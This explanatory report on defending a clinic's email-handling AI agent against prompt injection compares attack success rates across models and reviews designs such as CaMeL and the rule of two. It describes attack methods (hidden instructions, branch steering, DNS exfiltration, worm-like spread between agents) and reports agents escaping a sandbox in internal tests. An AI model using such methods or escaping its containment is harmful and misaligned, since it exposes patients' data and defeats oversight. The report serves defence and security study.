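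Model developers also publish figures, and the table combines some of them with results from Gray Swan's tests. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for its February 2026 successor come from VentureBeat. Where a test allowed several attempts, the rate is the chance that at least one succeeded.

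| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks from Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks from Gray Swan | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks from Gray Swan | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, without extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, without extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
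| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, without extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | 1 (average) | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | 1 (average) | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests | 15 | 8.5% |

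OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is clearly harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. The attack success rate fell by a factor of about 18 on OpenAI's own test and about 3 on Gray Swan's. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company also uses to train its models, and a model tends to do best against the type of attack it has trained on. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents the attacker as a way to find weaknesses and fix them before release.

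Gray Swan's figures are also biased. The company selected the 1,810 attacks from contests in early 2026, so they are probably stronger than most of what the clinic would receive. However, the contestants developed them before GPT-6 Astra came out, and someone attacking that model directly could tailor their attacks to it.

An agent's resistance to hijacking can depend as much on the setting as on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment but failed 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when it operated a graphical interface. If the clinic's booking software has no interface for other programs, so that the agent has to work through the screen, the coding result is little evidence that the agent will be safe. In another OpenAI test, the agent had a browsing task and could read a simulated message board full of instructions to disclose private information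 or act improperly in other ways. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke failures. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

A company's cheaper models can be much weaker against indirect injection. Bao (2026), in the Chinese-language *OpenAI: GPT-6 Shows Stronger Resistance to Jailbreak Attacks*, gives OpenAI's indirect injection scores for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which correspond to attack success rates of 2.87% and 4.20%. Those are about 14 and 20 times the rate for GPT-6 Astra. Luna runs the free version of ChatGPT, so a receptionist who pasted a patient's email into it would be using the weakest of the three models. The clinic would have to weigh the saving against the higher attack success rate.

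There is less evidence on Google's Gemini 4. The security company PromptArmor's benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark in which attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon have succeeded. This suggests that the model is hard to hijack in simpler tests, though PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that its own test is the most demanding.

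The most recent large contest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures are only a rough guide to hijacking, because Gray Swan's contests collect jailbreaks, in which users try to get prohibited help from a model, as well as prompt injections.

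New models soon replace the ones in these tests, so published figures may not describe the version a clinic is using. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external indirect prompt injection benchmark. Anthropic released version 5.2 ten weeks later (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 in under eleven weeks (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

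### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The table shows this probability for other success rates and numbers of attempts.

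| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.21% | 2% | 34% | 88% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% | more than 99.9% |

Two hundred emails over six months is only about one a day. Failed attempts also have few consequences for the attacker. A login page can lock an account after five wrong passwords, but an email that fails to hijack the agent may look like any other message the agent has handled.

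The formula is a first approximation, because attempts are not independent in practice. If they were, the single-attempt attack success rate of 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 would rise to 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, independent attempts would have reached 79% after about eight attempts, but reaching that rate in the test took 200.

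One reason is that a published success rate averages over many situations, and repeating an attack does not help in those where it always fails. Suppose one clinic in 100 has an agent that always follows a certain type of malicious email, and the other 99 have agents that never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who sends 200 of these emails to a randomly chosen clinic still has only a 1% chance of success, because the agent there will follow either all of them or none.

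The formula can also understate the risk. A real attacker learns from failures, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Attackers differ in skill, too. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in Gray Swan's November contest had any success, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to what an expert could do. An attacker could also automate the search for attacks that work, as OpenAI does for its own tests.

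For the same reason, a long series of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security than it looks. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which people tried to extract a secret from an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. About 6,000 attempts failed. If these were a random sample of all possible attacks, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05%. They were not, and Willison warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. He advises against using an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage. The clinic's agent could cause such damage because it can email health data to outsiders.

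Attacks on different organisations are not independent either. If a thousand clinics rent the same agent from one supplier, an email that hijacks one clinic's agent will probably work on many others, and the attacker can practise on a rented copy before emailing any of them. A clinic that has never received a suspicious email could then have a breach on the same day as hundreds of others, so it should estimate the likelihood of a breach from what is known about the product as well as from its own record of incidents.

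## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A persistent attacker may eventually hijack the clinic's agent, so the clinic also has to limit the damage. It can choose a model that attackers rarely fool and design the system so that a fooled model can do little harm. How far it can rely on the model depends on whether developers can fix prompt injection in the model itself, and specialists disagree about that.

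### Whether training can fix the flaw

Developers train models to ignore injected instructions and add filters that screen what the model reads and does. Results have improved quickly. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from May 2026, in 31.5% of attempts when it operated a browser without added safeguards, and in 0.5% with them. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against its successor, Opus 5, across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts fell from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5.

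A score of zero does not show that no attack works, and neither do the 6,000 failed attempts that Willison discusses. Much of Opus 4.8's protection also came from the safeguards around the model, so its result is weaker evidence of what training alone achieves.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argues that the flaw is inherent. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs as a command. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training and filters add a distinction that the model itself lacks. David C therefore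 calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers could fix Hardy's compiler, but on this view they can only reduce the risk from a language model, and an organisation that cannot accept the remaining risk should perhaps not use one.

Adaptive attackers, who study a defence and adjust to it, have defeated most published filters. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It cites the similar history of image-recognition models. However, the newest models are much harder to fool than those of 2024.

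An agent that can send health data to strangers should have protections that work even when the model fails. The clinic accepts that a human receptionist can be deceived, but an agent carries more risk because an attacker can rent a copy and try a thousand versions of a trick on it before targeting the clinic. A more resistant model is still worth paying for, since fewer attacks then reach the other protections.

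### Fixing the plan before reading the email

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known design that assumes the model may be fooled. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a receptionist asks the agent to read a patient's latest email, move her appointment to the day she wants and confirm the change.

1. A planning model receives the receptionist's request and writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the day, move the appointment, send a confirmation. It has not seen the email, so nothing in the email can influence the program.
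2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the planning model cannot read it.
3. When the program needs the day, the interpreter passes the email to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and returns its answer in a fixed format, such as a date.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
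5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, the details of the call and their labels, and then allows or blocks the call.

The first three steps would prevent a hidden instruction in an email from making the agent forward referral letters. The instruction may affect the quarantined model's output, but that model cannot search the mailbox and the program contains no step for forwarding letters, so at worst the model returns the wrong date.

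The labels deal with an attacker who leaves the plan alone and changes the data in it. If the program took the reply address from the email, for example, an attacker could supply their own address, and a correctly planned step would then send them the patient's details. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the usual rules for labels. If z is computed from x and y, then

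z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

and a rule for outgoing data permits the agent to send z only if every recipient belongs to readers(z). Suppose the clinic, the patient and the cardiologist may read a referral letter, while the clinic, the patient and the insurer may read an insurance record. A message that draws on both may go only to the clinic or the patient. The attacker's address is in neither set, so the software blocks the call. This works only if the clinic has correctly specified who may read each record.

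### How secure and how useful CaMeL is

*SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). SecureClaw, a rival design that lets the model choose each step as it goes, completed 59 (61%), but a small share of attacks succeeded against it.

CaMeL's low score may partly reflect how the researchers adapted it to the test. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL needs detailed descriptions of what each tool returns, because the planning model has to write code for results it has not seen. They supplied such descriptions and tested it on 112 maintenance tasks for industrial equipment. CaMeL still lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures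 occurred because the agent needed a step that became apparent only after a tool returned its result.

In a security test on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The test ran without the label policies, so this result measures the fixed plan alone. Much of the fall came from the older GPT-4.1, whose rate dropped from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, which suggests that these attacks are now too weak to show what CaMeL adds to the newest models. The better argument for the design is that a planning model that never reads the attacker's text cannot follow instructions in it.

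Strict labels can limit an agent's usefulness more than a fixed plan does. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent completed 33.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks under the labelling rules of FIDES, a design related to CaMeL. It completed 62.5% under rules based on where data came from, and 83.7% when the only protection was a filter that limited which tools it could use. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that tracking labels also slows agents down considerably. The delay would matter little at a clinic where patients can wait a few minutes for a reply.

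Kolluri and colleagues consider such comparisons unfair. An unprotected agent completes more tasks because the test lets it take risky actions freely, whereas in practice a person would have to approve many of them. They argue that the secure design should get credit for every approval it makes unnecessary. This is a good point, but it doesn't apply to the clinic, whose current agent acts without waiting for approval.

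### Successors and remaining gaps

Several designs from 2026 extend CaMeL:

- Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs. The clinic could require that no plan ever sends a referral letter before a receptionist has confirmed the recipient. If a plan could break the rule, the software shows the planning model how, so that it can repair the plan. The check may also reject some safe plans, because it simplifies loops.
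- Multi-CaMeL, from Peters-Gill and colleagues, protects agents that delegate to one another. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database. The first agent copied a summary of the database into its written request to the third, which took the hidden instruction for part of the request and emailed job applicants' data to an outsider. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, and no attack in their test got through.
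- *SPA* (2026) applies a fixed plan and labels to agents that persist from one request to the next. At the clinic, a claim from an email should still count as untrusted months later.
- *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the quarantined model use tools, but restricts them once it has read untrusted data. This design and CaMeL both resisted all 105 attacks in one part of AgentDojo.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote a branching plan in advance. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks, and the agents retained at most 57% of leading models' performance. The clinic would therefore do better to buy booking software that other programs can control directly.

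Foerster and colleagues also describe an attack they call branch steering, which a fixed plan does not prevent. The attacker cannot add a step but can influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it because its plan includes closing cookie notices.

CaMeL's labels have a gap too. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email mentions chest pain. If the email doesn't mention it, "urgent" stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though the email determined its value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this weakness, and Multi-CaMeL inherits it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL also treats the user's first request as trusted. A receptionist who pasted a stranger's email into that request would pass it directly to the planning model.

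### The rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for organisations that cannot build such a system. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as a person's approval. Stealing data by injection depends on all three, because the attacker's text has to get in, reach something valuable and cause the agent to send it out. Meta adapted the name from a rule for the Chromium browser and drew on Willison's "lethal trifecta", a similar warning.

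The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum threshold that organisations should never cross. It gives the example of an agent that answers email automatically. The AEPD says the configuration "should not be allowed" if the agent receives unchecked email, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and acts by itself. The AEPD also describes three combinations that an organisation could manage.

| What the agent combines | The AEPD's condition | Example at the clinic |
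|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled input and sensitive information | No automatic action, inside or outside the organisation, without human supervision | The agent reads emails and patient records but only drafts replies |
| Sensitive information and automatic action | Guarantees that the information is sound and secure | The agent sends reminders from the clinic's records and reads no incoming email |
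| Uncontrolled input and automatic action | No access to sensitive information or personal data | The agent answers questions about opening hours |

The AEPD counts changing long-term memory and copying sensitive information to another internal store as actions, so an agent that only takes notes can break the rule.

Meta warns that an agent that follows the rule can still make mistakes and that a person may confirm a warning without reading it. The AEPD adds that the rule covers only cybersecurity, so an organisation must separately ensure, for example, that the agent uses no more personal data than it needs. Applying the rule to each session separately also leaves a loophole, because a poisoned memory can bring a stranger's text into a session that appears to have no untrusted input.

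### Redesigning the clinic's agent

The clinic's agent reads strangers' emails, holds health data and sends replies by itself, so it breaks the rule in much the same way as the AEPD's example. CaMeL would not fit the agent directly either, because it requires a trusted person to make the request, and the clinic's requests arrive in strangers' emails. Foerster and colleagues note that such designs work poorly when untrusted text determines which actions are necessary. The clinic can avoid this problem by writing the plans itself, since most patients make one of a few requests.

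The redesigned system has four parts:

1. A model with no tools or memory reads each email and fills in a form. The form has fixed choices, such as "move appointment" and "Thursday", and no space for free text.
2. Ordinary software works out which patient the email concerns and opens access to that patient's appointments only.
3. The software carries out the clinic's plan for that type of request. To move an appointment, it checks the calendar, makes the change and sends a standard confirmation to the address in the patient's record, whatever address the email came from.
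4. Emails that fit none of the plans go to a second model, which can read the email and that patient's record but can only draft a reply. A receptionist checks the draft and sends it. The screen shows the draft without loading links or images, since these could leak data.

For Monday's email about the cardiology appointment, the form records the move to Thursday and the change of insurer. The software moves the appointment and prompts a receptionist to confirm the insurer. The form has no field for the mother's dementia, so that detail does not enter the agent's memory, but the receptionist can still read it in the email and arrange help.

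An attacker could still write in the patient's name and have her appointment moved, which is a case of branch steering. The damage would be limited to her appointments, and the confirmation would go to her, so she could object. This may not be enough for a heart scan, so the clinic could text the number in her record and make the change only after she replies.

A strict reader of the AEPD's text could say that the system still breaks the rule, because an uncontrolled email leads to an automatic change in a patient's data. Meta's version of the rule is easier to satisfy, since it lets an email agent that reads untrusted messages write to trusted recipients by itself. The clinic's best argument is that no model that has read an email can act, and that the software accepts only values from a fixed list. The clinic should record this argument in its impact assessment. If the supervisory authority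 disagreed, the clinic could also have a receptionist approve the changes.

The main drawback is that the agent is less flexible. If 32 of the day's 40 emails fit one of the plans, the receptionist has to deal with the other eight, which the original agent would have tried to handle.

### Narrow permissions

Least privilege means giving an agent only the data and permissions its current task needs. David C repeats a simple version from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent handling a patient's email should be able to see and move her appointments, as she could by telephone, but not read another patient's letters.

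Credentials can enforce this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving each task its own token, which the software exchanges for narrower, short-lived credentials as the work proceeds. For example, a credential could allow the clinic's software to move one patient's appointment and expire after ten minutes. The software should keep credentials out of the model's input so the model cannot disclose them. A hijacked agent can still misuse a credential until it expires. OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent does not necessarily cancel the credentials it has obtained, so the clinic needs a way to stop the agent and cancel its credentials.

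Lists of permitted tools and recipients (allowlists) further limit what a hijacked agent can do. The AEPD recommends a catalogue that records the version and reliability of each service, with a shorter list for each type of processing. The clinic's list might contain the calendar, the insurance check and the email addresses in patients' records. The clinic needs to review the list when a supplier updates a tool, because the update may let a read-only tool change or send data.

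A list of approved tools is unsafe if any tool on it is unsafe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers. It did not ask before running one that only tests whether a server is reachable. But this command looks up the server's name, and an attacker could have the agent put secret data in that name. EchoLeak exploited an approved Microsoft service in a similar way. The clinic should test what each approved tool can send, alone and combined with the others.

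### Sandboxes, cut-offs and reversible actions

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can reach only what the organisation has made available. The AEPD mentions containers, small virtual machines and terminals restricted to approved commands. The clinic could open attachments in a sandbox without internet access, so that a malicious file could not contact an attacker.

Sandboxes can fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal tests, running with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A sandbox also doesn't block permitted actions, so if an agent is allowed to send email from inside it, an attacker who hijacks the agent can send email too.

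Step limits cap the number of actions an agent may take on one task, and automatic cut-offs ("circuit breakers") stop it when something unusual happens. The AEPD's examples of such events include endless loops and mass access to data. A limit per email is more useful to the clinic than a daily one. If the agent normally sends 40 emails a day and the cut-off is 60, an attacker could steal 20 patients' records on an ordinary day without triggering it. A rule that the agent may open only one patient's record per email would stop the theft at the second patient. The clinic also needs staff who can take over after a cut-off, because an attacker could trigger one deliberately to keep the agent offline.

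David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine their attacks and their early failures may be visible. At the clinic, repeated attempts to use a forbidden tool would justify an investigation even if the software had blocked them all.

The clinic can make some actions reversible. It can keep earlier versions of the calendar, keep deleted records recoverable for 30 days, and hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the emails before they are sent, and the clinic cannot take back health data once an outsider has read it. Keeping recoverable copies also means storing personal data for longer. OpenAI suggests asking what the worst outcome is that an agent can cause before anyone else has to make a decision. The original agent could send out its whole memory, while the worst the redesigned one can do is probably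 to move an appointment wrongly.

### When a person should approve

Human approval can block an attack that every other measure has missed, but people stop paying attention when they have too much to approve. If a receptionist approves 40 replies a day on 250 days a year, and one of those 10,000 replies results from an attack, she will be approving out of habit by the time it arrives.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses 11 real attacks and finds that two involved a failure to allow for human error. It notes that users may approve a request they do not understand and administrators may set permissions too broadly. These cases show that approval can fail, but they do not measure how quickly a reviewer's attention declines.

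Kolluri and colleagues measured how many approvals different designs needed on AgentDojo. Simple labels let the software recognise some actions as safe, which cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, also uses the labels when it plans, and it cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. The tests contained no attacks and assumed that a person would approve each request, so they show that people would have fewer requests to review, but not that they would make better decisions.

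PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a piece of text as trustworthy, instead of approving every action that follows from it. An email listing ten tasks then needs one decision instead of ten. At the clinic, this would be dangerous if the email also contained an instruction in white text on a white background. The receptionist would endorse the request she could see, and the software would then trust the hidden instruction as well. To prevent this, she would need to see the email as plain text, exactly as the model receives it.

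The AEPD recommends approval for actions that have a high impact, cannot be undone or are out of character for the agent. It counts sending communications among the irreversible ones. Approving every email would bring back the 10,000 decisions a year, so the clinic should reserve approval for:

- replies that contain health information in free text
- any message to a recipient who is not in the patient's record
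- changes to a patient's contact details, insurer or allergies
- permanent deletion

The clinic could require two people to approve sending out many patients' records at once. The AEPD suggests this safeguard for processing that has a great impact on people.

The receptionist should see the full text, the attachments, the recipient and where the recipient's address came from. The agent's summary is not enough, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading one. She also needs authority to refuse, suitable training and enough time, which are among the AEPD's conditions for effective supervision. Thirty seconds may be enough for a short reply but not for a three-page referral letter. If she misses an attack, the clinic cannot simply blame her, since the AEPD warns against shifting all responsibility to the supervisor.

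### What each measure stops and misses

The clinic needs a combination of measures, because each one leaves some attacks open.

| Measure | Attack it stops | Attack it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained to resist injection | Most known injections | New or persistent attacks | Often a more expensive model |
| Filters on incoming text | Familiar wording | Attacks adapted to the filter; false facts | False alarms |
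| A plan fixed in advance, as in CaMeL | Instructions that add new actions | Branch steering; false data within a planned step | Fewer completed tasks; detailed tool descriptions |
| Labels checked before each action | Sending data to people who may not read it | Misuse that the policy allows; gaps in the tracking | Slower agent; work to define labels |
| The rule of two | Theft that needs untrusted input, private data and outside action together | Agent mistakes; text carried over by a poisoned memory | Splitting the agent or supervising it |
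| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Access to other patients' data or other services | Misuse within the task before the credential expires | More complex software |
| Lists of permitted tools and recipients | Contact with unknown services and addresses | Misuse of an approved tool | Regular review; exceptions for staff to handle |
| Sandbox | Malicious files reaching other systems | Misuse of permitted actions; escapes | Set-up and maintenance |
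| Step limits and automatic cut-offs | Mass theft and endless loops | Theft of a single record | Interruptions, which an attacker can provoke |
| Reversible actions | Lasting changes or deletions | Disclosure, once someone has read the data | Delays; longer storage of data |
| Human approval | Unusual actions that a reviewer can recognise | Attacks that look routine or reach a tired reviewer | Staff time |

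## Why systems of many agents and suppliers are hard to investigate

The clinic can limit its own agent, but it has much less control over the companies the agent depends on. If personal data leak somewhere along that chain, the clinic may need the other companies' records to find out what happened.

### A chain of agents and suppliers

A multi-agent system consists of several agents, often run by different organisations, that divide work and exchange messages. Suppose the clinic's agent starts arranging heart scans at a hospital. The clinic rents the agent from a software company, which uses another company's language model. The agent reaches the insurance check through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting agents to tools. It negotiates times with the hospital's scheduling agent through A2A (Agent to Agent), a standard for messages between agents. To compare the two calendars,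 the clinic's agent creates a temporary agent, which it deletes after finding a free time.

Five organisations now take part in booking one scan, and the hospital's agent probably has a model and tools from other suppliers. The arrangement is decentralised, meaning that no single organisation controls or observes all of it. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that people may not be able to see what agents send each other, and that agents created for one task and then removed make oversight even harder. Removing such an agent also deletes its short-term memory, so there is no record of what it read unless someone logged it.

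### How a compromise spreads

An attacker who hijacks the clinic's agent can use it to send instructions to the hospital's agent. That agent also has difficulty telling instructions from content, and its developers may have set it up to trust a partner's messages more than a stranger's email. If the two agents share memory, such as a store of booking notes, an entry planted through the clinic can influence the hospital's agent without any message passing between them. Attackers can also use delegated credentials. If the hospital has given the clinic's agent a token for booking scans, anyone who controls the agent or steals the token can use it.

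*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how far malicious instructions can spread between copies of the personal agent OpenClaw. The attack first gets an agent to copy the instructions into a configuration file that the agent loads each time it starts. The agent then carries out the attacker's command and passes the instructions to other agents it meets. All three stages succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The success rate ranged from 40% to 84% across five language models, and was 82% when the instructions came in an add-on from a marketplace.

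The instructions passed through as many as five agents in a row, the longest chain the researchers tested. Chains were shorter when agents had to reword the instructions, because the wording became vaguer each time. Investigators who searched for the original text would also miss the reworded copies. In some trials an agent did not carry out the harmful command but still passed the instructions on. An organisation could therefore find no damage in its own systems and still be the source of another's breach. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack completely, but hardly any of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined used effective controls.

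In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. The first agent, which already held a malicious text, got 61% of the agents it met to adopt it. Later agents that had saved the text among their basic instructions still succeeded 55% of the time, but those that had saved it in an ordinary file succeeded only 17% of the time. Spread also depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to take part, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

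A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's basic instructions, stopped almost all the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for such attacks on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found several attempts, none very successful. They consider the risk real but limited for now. The clinic may as well add the warning, which is easy to do, but an attacker who wants one referral letter does not need instructions that keep spreading.

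Microsoft tested a case closer to this, in which a single malicious message passed from agent to agent, collected private data at each step and drew in agents that had no part in the task. According to Microsoft, even GPT-5 struggled in such networks, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been nearly immune to prompt injection in an earlier simulated marketplace. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differ, but it suggests that the clinic should not rely on tests of individual agents.

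The AEPD describes a related weakness, the "single point of compromise". Agents that depend on one another may share a memory, a messaging protocol or a central planner, and an attacker who breaks into any of these can compromise every activity that uses the system. If the clinic's shared memory also served billing and staff scheduling, investigators would have to check patients' bills and employees' records after an attack that began with an appointment.

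### Salesloft Drift

An attack on one supplier can expose hundreds of its customers. Drift, an AI chat agent from the American company Salesloft, answers visitors to companies' websites. Many companies had connected it to their customer databases at Salesforce, and Drift held access tokens for those connections. Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers had stolen the tokens and used them from 8 to 18 August 2025 to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The tokens gave the attackers the chat agent's access directly, so they did not have to deceive it. They also searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems.

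Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Many customers learned of the theft from one of their suppliers. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, heard from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, six days after attackers had finished copying its customer support records. These records contained contact details and whatever customers had written when asking for help. Cloudflare told its own customers on 2 September.

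The first account of the incident was also incomplete, covering only the connections to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google warned that the attackers had obtained tokens for other services and had read email in a few Google Workspace accounts. It advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the product as stolen. A customer that had checked only Salesforce after the first announcement would have had to start its investigation again.

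### Logs split among companies

If a stranger quotes from a patient's referral letter and the clinic wants to know how he obtained it, the evidence could be in five places.

| Organisation | What its logs may show | What they probably leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Incoming and outgoing emails, calendar changes | Why the agent acted as it did |
| Software company | Each step the agent took, each tool call | What the recipients did with the data |
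| Model company | The text the model read and produced | Whether the software carried out the model's tool calls |
| Insurance-check supplier | Requests from the agent and the answers to them | Which email led to a request |
| Hospital | Messages from the clinic's agent, changes to scan bookings | Which patient or member of staff the agent was acting for |

Collecting all five sets of logs would not be enough, because investigators must also match entries that describe the same event. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how easily this matching can go wrong in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*. They gave language models 64 recorded actions by agents in a simulated bank and asked the models to work out where details such as account numbers had come from. The agents had cited their sources with labels such as "in-3", and a separate table recorded which document each label meant.

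Without the table, Anthropic's Sonnet model still named a source in 26 of the 28 cases where only the table could have identified it. These answers were guesses, and although 22 were right, a correct guess would not help the clinic meet its burden of proof in court. Yun and colleagues recommend preserving the table with the logs. Similarly, the companies in the clinic's chain could give each booking a reference number that they all record.

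### Actions under the user's identity

An agent often acts with a person's credentials or through an organisation-wide account. If a receptionist's agent opens the referral letter with her login, the document system records her name. The clinic might then question her about something she did not do, or dismiss real staff misuse as an agent error. Agents that work by controlling the screen cause the same problem, since the booking software may not distinguish their clicks from hers.

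Separate accounts for agents help, but the AEPD points out that they multiply quickly and become hard to monitor. The hospital would still see only that the clinic's agent had made a request. To connect the request to a person, the clinic has to keep its own record of who or what started each task, including tasks it gave to temporary agents.

### Runs that investigators cannot repeat

Engineers often find a fault in ordinary software by running it again with the same input. An agent may take a different path the second time, because its model generates words partly at random and because the outside world has changed. The AEPD notes that a slight delay in another service's answer can change the whole plan. An exact repeat becomes less likely as the task gets longer. If an agent had a 95% chance of repeating its original choice at each step, it would repeat a 29-step task exactly only about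 23% of the time (0.95^29).

Yun and colleagues had one incident suitable for a test of this kind. They ran the task twice unchanged and twice without the suspected input. The incident did not recur in any of the four runs, so they could not tell whether that input had caused it.

The AEPD recommends recording the information needed to repeat a run, including the inputs, the data passed between steps and the settings that control randomness. The clinic can record its own part of this, but it cannot restore a model the supplier has withdrawn or the hospital's calendar as it was that morning. Investigators are more likely to be able to replay a single step from its saved input than a whole run, and even then the model may answer differently.

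### Causes that lie weeks back

If the cause is a poisoned memory, the log of the run that sent the referral letter might show that the agent followed a stored instruction, but not how that instruction got into memory. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) points out that in some incidents an attacker plants the content outside the application, for example by editing a document that the application later reads. The application's logs then cover the attack only from the point where the application reads the planted content.

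If an attacker plants an instruction on 1 March and the agent follows it on 10 June, 101 days later, a supplier that deletes its logs after 90 days will no longer have the entry showing how the instruction got there. The planted content can last much longer than the logs. In each of 90 tests by Zhang and colleagues, the malicious instructions were still in the agent's configuration after five restarts.

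The Drift investigation had to go back even further, though not because of memory poisoning. Investigators found that attackers had accessed Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, between March and June 2025. Customers' own logs for August showed the theft but not the break-in that had made it possible.

### How accurately tools can trace a failure

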